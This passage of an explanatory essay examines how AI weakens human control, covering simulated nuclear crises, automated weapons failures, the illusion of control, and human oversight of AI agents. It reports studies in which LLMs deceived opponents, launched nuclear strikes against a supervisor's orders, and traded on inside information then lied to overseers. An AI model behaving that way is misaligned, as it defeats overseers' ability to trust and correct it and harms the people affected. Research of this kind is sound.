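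In the formula, r was close to 1 for the computers that received the file. Having a thousand of them made a company no safer than having one, and a spare computer with the same software was useless as a backup. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected program's installations were running again.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and to let customers decide when to install them. This provides some of the benefit of variety without requiring different software. If 1% of the 8 million computers had received the file first, about 80,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. AI companies could introduce new models in the same way. That would catch a fault that appears within hours of installation, but not one like the LLM traders' response to false commentary. Such a fault would stay hidden until someone published the commentary, perhaps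 long after every customer had the model.

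## Military use: AI on both sides of a conflict

In a war, the enemy would write the kind of false comments that researchers used to mislead the LLM traders. The enemy also keeps its own systems secret and gains whenever the other side's fail. Control depends on predicting the short-term effects of one's own corrections, and an army has to predict them while its opponent tries to make those predictions wrong.

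### Two systems that answer each other

Suppose two rival countries each let software respond to hostile acts, and a single number measures how hostile each act is. Country A's software answers every act with one *a* times as hostile, and country B's software answers with one *b* times as hostile. Each full exchange multiplies the hostility by *a* × *b*. With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the dispute slowly dies down. If *b* is 0.9 instead, the product is 1.08 and the hostility roughly doubles after nine exchanges. Diplomats would have about nine days to step in before it doubles if each exchange takes a day, but only nine minutes if each takes a minute.

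Real forces choose from a few distinct actions and don't respond this regularly, but the example shows why testing is of limited use. A's engineers can measure *a* as precisely as they like and still not know whether a dispute would grow, because that also depends on *b*, which B keeps secret and can change at any time. B's generals would probably call their software restrained, because it always responds with less harm than B has just suffered, yet the dispute still escalates.

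The computer scientist David Parnas raised a similar problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down missiles automatically. The political scientist Jon Lindsay recounts his objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions first. He also argued that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

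### Why AI might make a crisis less stable

Escalation would be less dangerous if each side could tell what the other meant. Leaders in a crisis send signals, such as putting bombers on alert, and rely on their opponents to read them correctly. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) point out that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, but now people may also have to understand the enemy's machines, while machines interpret the actions of people and other machines. The study drew on a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how often this would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommend running more games. Trading programs also intensified one another's reactions in the Flash Crash, but there an exchange could pause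 the market.

AI might also make a crisis more dangerous by working well. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that an earlier RAND working group worried that better surveillance and faster analysis could lead a country to believe its nuclear weapons were vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

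Some governments may see an advantage in giving up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy may hope that a president will back down at the last moment, but has less reason to expect that from an automated system.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

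During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an automated air defence system, killed three people on its own side. American units fired it at nine ballistic missiles, which it successfully engaged, and at two allied aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that it shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

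Patriot's computers identify objects in the sky and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, investigated Patriot's failures from August 2003 to June 2004. It still judged the system's missile defence a "substantial success", SpaceNews reports. But it found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

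Even a system that rarely misidentified aircraft could have engaged two wrong targets out of 11, because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. If allied aircraft had come within range 20,000 times, for example, two mistakes would mean one error in 10,000 encounters. Iraq had barely tested the system. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts that Iraq's jets never counterattacked and that the country launched only a few ballistic missiles. The board warned that future wars "will likely be more stressing". The US military responded by barring crews from using the fully automatic modes.

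In a third incident, a Patriot system targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired at its radar. This is the closest of the three to the escalation that pessimists fear, because one side's misidentification provoked a real attack from the other. The pilot and the Patriot crew served the same country, so they had no reason to keep fighting once they knew who the other was, whereas enemies would have. None of these systems was AI in the modern sense, so the cases show what automated identification can do in war, but not whether AI would identify targets better or worse.

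### LLMs in simulated crises

Nobody can observe how LLMs would behave in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers simulate one. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put a copy of the same LLM in charge of each of eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, each copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five LLMs ten times in each of three scenarios.

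All five LLMs escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of the game. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear attacks in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and noted that different instructions could have made the agents more or less aggressive.

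These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that had acted knew that this was unintended.

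At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went beyond nuclear signalling for 40 turns. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model chose it and twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

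The models also deceived each other. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its more serious ones. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of those eight games, it held back for most of the first 18 turns. Gemini expected a conventional attack on the 19th, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it acts under one.

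The game's rules help explain these results. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Each deadline also belonged to a particular scenario, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs without an opponent, asking for one decision at a time. It used many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats, and the model that chose to use nuclear weapons most often did so in 1.9% of answers.

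Repetition accounts for part of the gap between that result and nuclear use in 20 of Payne's 21 games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Differences in the scoring, the opponent's behaviour and the models may account for the rest.

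Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. A general who consulted such a model once might therefore get different advice by asking again.

A simulated crisis can reveal that a model is capable of deception or that a deadline may change its behaviour, but it can't show how likely a nuclear war is, because the researchers choose the rules and nobody dies. War games with human players have a similar limit. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games designed to simulate combat to study deterrence or escalation control. Comparing models with people is more informative. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which LLMs could be more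 aggressive than national-security experts. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting LLMs make nuclear decisions. These results therefore matter mainly for the advice that leaders might receive.

### The case for stability, and the false alarm of 1983

Supporters of military AI can argue that faster machines give people more time. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. If analysts need ten minutes to confirm an attack and AI needs one, the president has 29 minutes to think instead of 20. Better surveillance might also reassure a government that its rival is not preparing to attack. AI does not get tired or frightened, but Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rivera and colleagues cite research which found that heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

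Supporters and critics of automation can both cite the best-known Soviet false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he was not certain it was one. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

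Critics of automation say that a machine nearly started a war and a man prevented it. Defenders reply that the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty, and that software could have checked the satellites against the radar every time. Both sides have the facts right, but AI trained on earlier satellite data might have made the same mistake, because sunlight at that angle was rare. James Johnson, a scholar of strategy, points out in an article for the think tank CSIS that AI would have to learn from simulations because there is so little data on nuclear conflict.

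The value of a better warning system also depends on when the alarm comes. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm is real about one time in 1,000. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is real about half the time.

If AI cut false alarms to one night in 10,000, an alarm during that crisis would be real about 91% of the time. An officer in Petrov's position would see far fewer false alarms but find it much harder to dismiss the ones that remained. A second sensor would help him more, as long as the same sunlight could not set off both.

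### Whether AI replaces human judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) questions the common assumption that AI will speed up war and cause more accidental escalation. It distinguishes prediction (filling in missing information) from judgment (deciding what matters). Because the two are used together, human judgment becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. If AI identifies 100 possible targets a day instead of five, for example, someone has to decide 100 times whether the risk to civilians is acceptable.

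Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. It is riskier in targeting, where an army may know exactly what it wants to hit but have poor data. People keep the advantage in strategy, which combines poor data with difficult judgments. An enemy who cannot beat an AI system at the task it was built for will change the task, perhaps by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance. They therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

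Their evidence is mostly economic reasoning and military history, and it doesn't rule out sudden escalation. A long war might consist mainly of slow, indecisive fighting and still include a few minutes in which automated systems escalated in response to each other. A longer war would create more opportunities for this to happen.

In his later article, Lindsay argues that commercial AI depends on orderly institutions that war lacks. Companies can collect large amounts of data, train their systems repeatedly and rely on the law, whereas battles are rare, confusing and lawless. He expects armies that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic, and mocks the idea of war at machine speed, which he says is always ten years away. His argument is persuasive for tank battles but less so for cyberattacks, where software can practise millions of times on realistic copies of its targets. In July 2026, OpenAI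 agents attacked Hugging Face without any person planning it.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, is more pessimistic about combining people and machines. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a military model of decision-making. Johnson argues that orientation, which means understanding a situation in its political and cultural context, needs human experience. He also argues that limiting AI to small battlefield decisions would not contain its effects. For example, AI might recommend destroying a radar station to protect an aircraft, and a junior officer might agree. If the station is also part of the enemy's nuclear warning network, the enemy may think a nuclear attack has begun.

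Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect people to become more important, so they and Johnson disagree largely about whether prediction and judgment can stay separate. Johnson thinks the two become harder to separate under pressure, when tired officers tend to trust the machine. His argument is theoretical and predates the current generation of LLMs. Better models would weaken his claim that machines cannot understand context, but they would also make people more tempted to let machines judge.

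### Promises to keep humans in control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for such control.

A promise that humans will make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons does not restrict the use of AI in the steps before it. A president might decide personally whether to launch, but rely on AI to detect the attack, interpret the enemy's intentions and draw up the options. If Petrov had passed on the false alarm in 1983 and Soviet leaders had launched in response, they would not have broken such a promise, because they would have made the decision themselves. This kind of promise also does not restrict AI in conventional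 weapons, even though an attack on the wrong radar could start a nuclear crisis.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Limits on military AI would also be harder to inspect than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A single setting may determine whether software recommends a launch or orders one, and a government could change that setting after the inspectors left.

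## The illusion of control and the human supervisor

The fourth premise of the argument that AI weakens control is that people overestimate how much control they have, and so fail to correct the loss. For example, a president who makes the final decision to launch a missile may feel fully in charge, even if AI did most of the work leading up to it. The premise combines a claim about what people believe with a claim about what they do, and the evidence for the two differs.

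### Perceived and actual control

We can write the illusion of control as a subtraction:

illusion = perceived control − actual control.

Suppose a loan officer can veto any loan that an AI system approves. If she believes she stops 80% of the bad loans but actually stops 30%, her illusion of control is 50 percentage points. If she believes she stops 30% but actually stops 80%, it is −50 points, which means she has more control than she thinks.

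Overconfidence is different from the illusion of control. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy divide overconfidence into overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A loan officer who is too sure that house prices will rise is overconfident, but she isn't under an illusion of control unless she thinks her own actions make them rise.

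Automation bias means trusting a machine's advice over better evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%, even though the correct answer was in the image in front of them. Automation bias can occur without the illusion of control, but the two often go together. A radiologist has both if she gives in to wrong suggestions while being sure that she would overrule them.

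### Langer's lotteries and her critics

The American psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which she sold office workers $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. She let 27 people choose a ticket and handed one to each of the other 26. Shortly before the draw, she asked how much they would want for it if they sold it back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

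In another experiment, Langer varied how involved people were in a lottery. Some learned their three numbers on successive days and others all at once. She then offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds, and 64% of the people who had learned their numbers gradually refused, compared with 32% of the rest.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the first result. Kühberger and colleagues tried four times in 1995 and failed each time, according to the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015). *Click'n'Roll* found no sign of the illusion when comparing people who could take control of how a gamble was resolved with people who could not. The largest challenge is *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021), which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people who picked their own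 lottery numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who had no choice.

Klusowski and colleagues also explain how an experiment could seem to find the illusion where there is none. Langer's choosers may have liked their football player, or feared they would regret selling a ticket that went on to win. Some people also believe beforehand that one option is luckier. If 30 people in 100 think the middle one of three tickets is lucky, all 30 will take it when they can choose, and will rate their chances highly. If the researcher hands out tickets at random, only about ten of them will get it. The choosers will therefore look more optimistic on average, even though the act of choosing did not raise their confidence.

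A later experiment supports this account. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, told 3,064 people that a prize was equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and asked them for the odds on each. About 22% of those who had chosen a box gave unequal odds, as did about 22% of those who had been given one and 21% of those who answered before any box was picked. Superstitious people were more likely to give unequal odds.

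Clark and Wohl reply that the critics may have misrepresented Langer's argument. Real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and Langer treated choice as only one of several things that make skill and chance harder to tell apart. Their reply is fair to Langer, but the effect of choice itself still has little support. Her result on involvement, which Klusowski and colleagues did not retest, matters more here because a person who approves an AI system's decisions all day is involved in them without choosing much.

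### People who do have control

Lottery players have no control over the draw, so they can only overestimate their control, never underestimate it. The same is true of the traders in a well-known study. For *Trading on illusions* (2003), Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues asked 107 traders from four organisations to watch a moving graph and press three keys to raise it as high as they could. They told the traders that the keys might have some effect, but the keys did nothing. Traders who thought they had done better at this task got lower ratings from their managers and earned less. The illusion may have made them worse at their jobs, or something else may have caused both.

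In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) also studied people who had real control. Collins (2016), in a blog post about their paper, describes a task in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time overestimated their control, those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it, and only those with complete control judged it accurately. Gino and colleagues conclude that people both overestimate and underestimate their control, and that earlier experiments had tested only situations in which people overestimate it.

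These data warrant caution because journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about their data. Gino denies wrongdoing. Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for their joint work, that she handled all the data files for this paper. He adds that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely gave the same result.

If the finding holds, it counts against the fourth premise as a general rule, because a supervisor with a lot of control over an AI system would probably underrate it. But the finding is less reassuring about a loss of control. If people's estimates always fell halfway between the truth and 50%, a supervisor with 85% control would estimate it at 67.5%. If automation then cut her actual control to 15%, she would estimate it at 32.5%. She would have lost 70 points of control but noticed a loss of only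 35, and she would have gone from underrating her control by 17.5 points to overrating it by the same amount. The halfway rule is invented, and it does not fit the people with complete control, but a supervisor will underestimate her loss whenever her estimate falls by less than her actual control.

### How automation could produce the illusion

In experiments that began with Jenkins and Ward in 1965, people pressed buttons to make a "Score" light come on and then estimated how much control they had over it. Their estimates depended on how often the light came on and hardly at all on whether the buttons worked. Clark and Wohl likewise report that frequent actions and frequent good outcomes strengthen the illusion of control. A supervisor who approves hundreds of decisions by a reliable AI system acts often and sees good outcomes, though they would have been just as good without her.

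Even a control that does nothing can reassure people. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on an attack. Those who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less, although the dial had no effect. A partly effective control can do something similar. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who could adjust a program that recommended citations found the same recommendations more relevant. But people who see that their feedback changes nothing become more frustrated than if they had no control, according to the same article. The illusion therefore lasts longest when people cannot easily tell whether their control works, as when a supervisor signs off on a decision that was probably right anyway.

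Precise figures may also create an illusion of control, and Danielsson's argument about financial regulation is mostly about such figures. Suppose a share's daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% in calm years. A model trained on those years will predict that the share loses more than 2.33% on one day in 100. If the standard deviation rises to 4% in a crisis, losses of that size occur on 28 days in 100. The figure is correct to two decimal places for the calm years, but that precision doesn't show how long those years will last.

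The shortage of data on crises is only part of the problem. In the slides *Illusion of Control*, Danielsson (2023) distinguishes between shocks from outside the financial system, such as an asteroid, and risk that people in the market create by reacting to one another. Models mostly measure the first kind, but the large crises come from the second. He notes that all the signs pointed to low risk in 2003, yet the crisis of 2008 grew out of decisions people had made years earlier. He therefore claims in *Perceived and actual risk* that the models underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterwards.

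Danielsson holds that this affects the authorities as well as the banks. In later slides for the International Monetary Fund, he calls it axiomatic that crises happen where the authorities are not looking (Danielsson, 2024). As a remedy, he proposes in LSE's *The illusion of control* a wider variety of financial institutions that would respond differently to the same event, even if regulators had to stop treating all firms alike. Quinn (2023), in a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, thinks he makes a strong case for rethinking the present safeguards. However, the case rests on the history of crises, and nobody asked regulators in 2003 how much control they thought they had. Some may have doubted the figures but lacked the authority to act.

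### Trust earned in ordinary conditions

Danielsson and Uthemann extend the argument to AI using the banking concept of wrong-way risk, in which exposure to a danger grows as the danger gets worse. In their account, firms come to trust AI on simple, repetitive tasks and then give it harder and more important ones. This may continue until AI is doing work beyond its abilities. They compare this to the Peter principle, which says that organisations promote people until they reach jobs they cannot do. Financial crises differ in detail, so AI would be least reliable when its decisions mattered most.

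A good record offers little protection against rare failures. If a system makes the right decision on every ordinary day and the wrong one on every rare day, and one day in 1,000 is rare, it has a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a mistake. After such a year, its owner would probably give it more authority.

One of Danielsson and Uthemann's examples is an AI system that sets margins, the deposits traders must put down to hold a position. If the system underestimates risk and sets the margin too low, it increases the risk by letting traders hold larger positions. With a margin of 5%, a trader with $1 million can hold $20 million of shares, and a 4% fall in price costs her $800,000. If the system has data only from calm markets and sets the margin at 2%, she can hold $50 million of shares, and the same fall costs her $2 million, twice what she has.

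Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms would keep the usual promise to leave important decisions to people, because a firm that removes people can act faster than its competitors. They also doubt that people could supervise AI at the speed it works. A supervisor may also be unable to rely on the system's reports. They cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which an LLM instructed to obey securities law and maximise profit received inside information, traded on it, and then lied to the people overseeing it.

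Danielsson and Uthemann compare AI in a crisis with AI on a normal day. To show that handing decisions to AI weakens control, they would have to compare AI with people in the same crisis, and people also experience few crises. A banker who joined the industry in 2010 had never seen a run like that of 2008. The comparison could go either way. People can reason from general principles when nothing in their experience fits, but increasingly so can LLMs, which are also trained on accounts of past crises. Danielsson and Uthemann cite studies in which AI improved the prediction of financial crises, but add that this may not extend to crises without precedent. Their argument is strongest on how politicians and regulators will react in a future crisis. No dataset contains these reactions, since the people concerned do not yet know what they will do.

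Nowotny's self-fulfilling predictions could produce a less visible form of the illusion. A bank whose forecast helps to cause a default may underrate its control, because it believes it only predicted the default. A borrower who changes her spending to suit a credit score may overrate hers, feeling that she is taking charge of her future while she follows somebody else's forecast of it. Her sense of control is partly justified, since the score may rise, but the bank decides what the score rewards. Nowotny offers this as an interpretation of how people live with algorithms, and testing it would require surveys of both borrowers and lenders.

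### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what automation leaves for people to do in chemical plants and other industrial processes. She observed that designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

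People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the machine can no longer compensate.

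Taking over is harder still. Without practice, operators lose manual skill and the knowledge of how to diagnose faults. An operator who has been running a process knows its recent history, but one who has just taken over has to reconstruct it. Operators also take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need to be more skilled than before. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

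The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 followed this pattern closely. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.

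The ice cleared within about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power where they were, the aircraft would have kept flying. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He kept pulling back for most of the rest of the flight, which deepened the stall.

The warning then stopped, although the stall had got worse. The measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the trouble. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and had to work out what was happening from instruments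 that seemed to contradict one another. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The French investigators, the BEA, found in their 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable speed readings or manual flying at high altitude. Other crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way and landed safely, so a person could manage the task. The investigators asked for more practice in manual flying and stall recovery.

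The pilots soon realised that they were not in control. One of them told the captain that they had lost control of the aeroplane and understood nothing. If anyone overestimated the crew's control, it was the people who had designed the arrangement, approved it and trained the crew. They had counted on two pilots to take over within seconds in a situation the crew had never practised. The fourth premise may fit organisations better than individuals here. A company can list "the operator takes over" among its safeguards for years without anyone finding out whether the operator can. The crash shows where the safeguard was weak, but it doesn't show that flying became more dangerous, because jets with this kind of automation still have far fewer fatal accidents than earlier jets.

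### Losing skill

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested which flying skills pilots forget. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator as the researchers switched off more and more of the automation. The pilots' manual skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that practice at steering would not improve, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

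The first such result with AI in medicine came from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

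Deskilling is one explanation, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of examinations at the centres, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or hurry could have played a part. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their unaided rate before it was introduced. Most trials find that AI raises detection, so it is unlikely to have made the doctors worse while they were using it, and a change in the patients or the pace of work probably accounts for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 examinations, though a doctor might get used to waiting for the computer's marker much sooner.

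The study did not measure how well the doctors thought they were doing. If they believed they still found adenomas at the same rate as before, they overestimated their unaided ability and would have had no reason to practise.

### People checking AI agents

Someone who uses an AI agent has to oversee it as well as do her own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. If an agent requests approval 200 times a day and each request needs two minutes of thought, checking them all properly would take six hours and forty minutes.

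Better displays may not help. In three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read the usual log of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Confidence is close to perceived control and accuracy is close to actual control, so the gap between the two seems to have widened.

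*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest to measuring the illusion of control directly. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes gave correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The researchers recorded how confident participants were, what they looked at and did, and whether they caught the defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

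However, confidence that code is right is not quite a belief about one's own control. No published study seems to have directly compared how much control people think they have over an AI system with how much they actually have. Researchers could do this with the method of Gino and colleagues, setting a supervisor's interventions to change what the AI system does 15% of the time for some people and 85% for others, then asking each person to estimate the rate. They would also need to test people at work over months. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their jobs.

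Several studies that measured only the feeling of control found that AI lowers it, which counts against the fourth premise. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 20 people used one assistant that did whole tasks for them and another that guided them step by step. Eighteen felt more in control of a spreadsheet with the guiding assistant, and 16 felt more in control of a design program with it. Eleven called full automation a gamble. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less control over their emails when they answered an AI system's questions than when they wrote without AI or prompted it in their own words.

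People can also notice that they have lost control and not mind. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, of whom 78% rated their satisfaction highly but only 45% rated their sense of control highly. If this is typical, the second half of the fourth premise could be true without the first. People would fail to take back control because they like the results or because their competitors haven't taken it back either, and correcting their beliefs would change little.

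### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review each decision. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms they should not use at all.

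A hypothetical agency uses software that flags 1,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, 300 of them wrongly. The officer who reviews the flagged claims corrects 30 of the errors. That leaves 270 people without money they are entitled to, and the agency can tell a court or a newspaper that a human made every decision. Without the officer, the agency might never have been allowed to use software whose fraud flags are wrong three times in ten. The vendor can also blame the errors on the officer, who can blame them on the software.

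Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and give evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead. A defender of the present rules could answer that the 30 people whose claims the officer restored are better off than they would be with no officer, which is true if the agency would use the software anyway. Green's argument is strongest where the promise of review got the software approved, but agencies seldom record whether they would have used it without that promise.

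### What can help a supervisor

The oldest remedy is practice. Airlines can rehearse rare failures in simulators, and after Air France 447 regulators put more emphasis on training for stalls and manual flying. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short time on each shift, if the process allows it. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI, although those patients would lose whatever benefit it brings. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can rehearse a fault they have not thought of, so training has to teach general methods of diagnosis as well as fixed responses. The performance of the pilots in Casner's simulator suggests the same.

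Alarms help if they last as long as the danger, unlike the one in the A330, and if they direct attention to the cases that need it. A supervisor whose screen flags five doubtful decisions out of 200 has time to examine each one. But she then depends on the machine to detect which decisions are doubtful, and the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were of a kind that triggers no alarm.

A supervisor also needs feedback on her own performance, which she doesn't get from reviewing decisions that are mostly correct. Airport security software provides it by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and then telling the screener whether she spotted them. A bank could do the same for its loan officer by mixing ten invented bad loans into the 200 she reviews each day. If she catches four, she and the bank learn that her veto stops about 40% of bad loans. The invented loans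 also make errors common enough to be worth looking for. But, like training, they test only for faults the bank has thought of.

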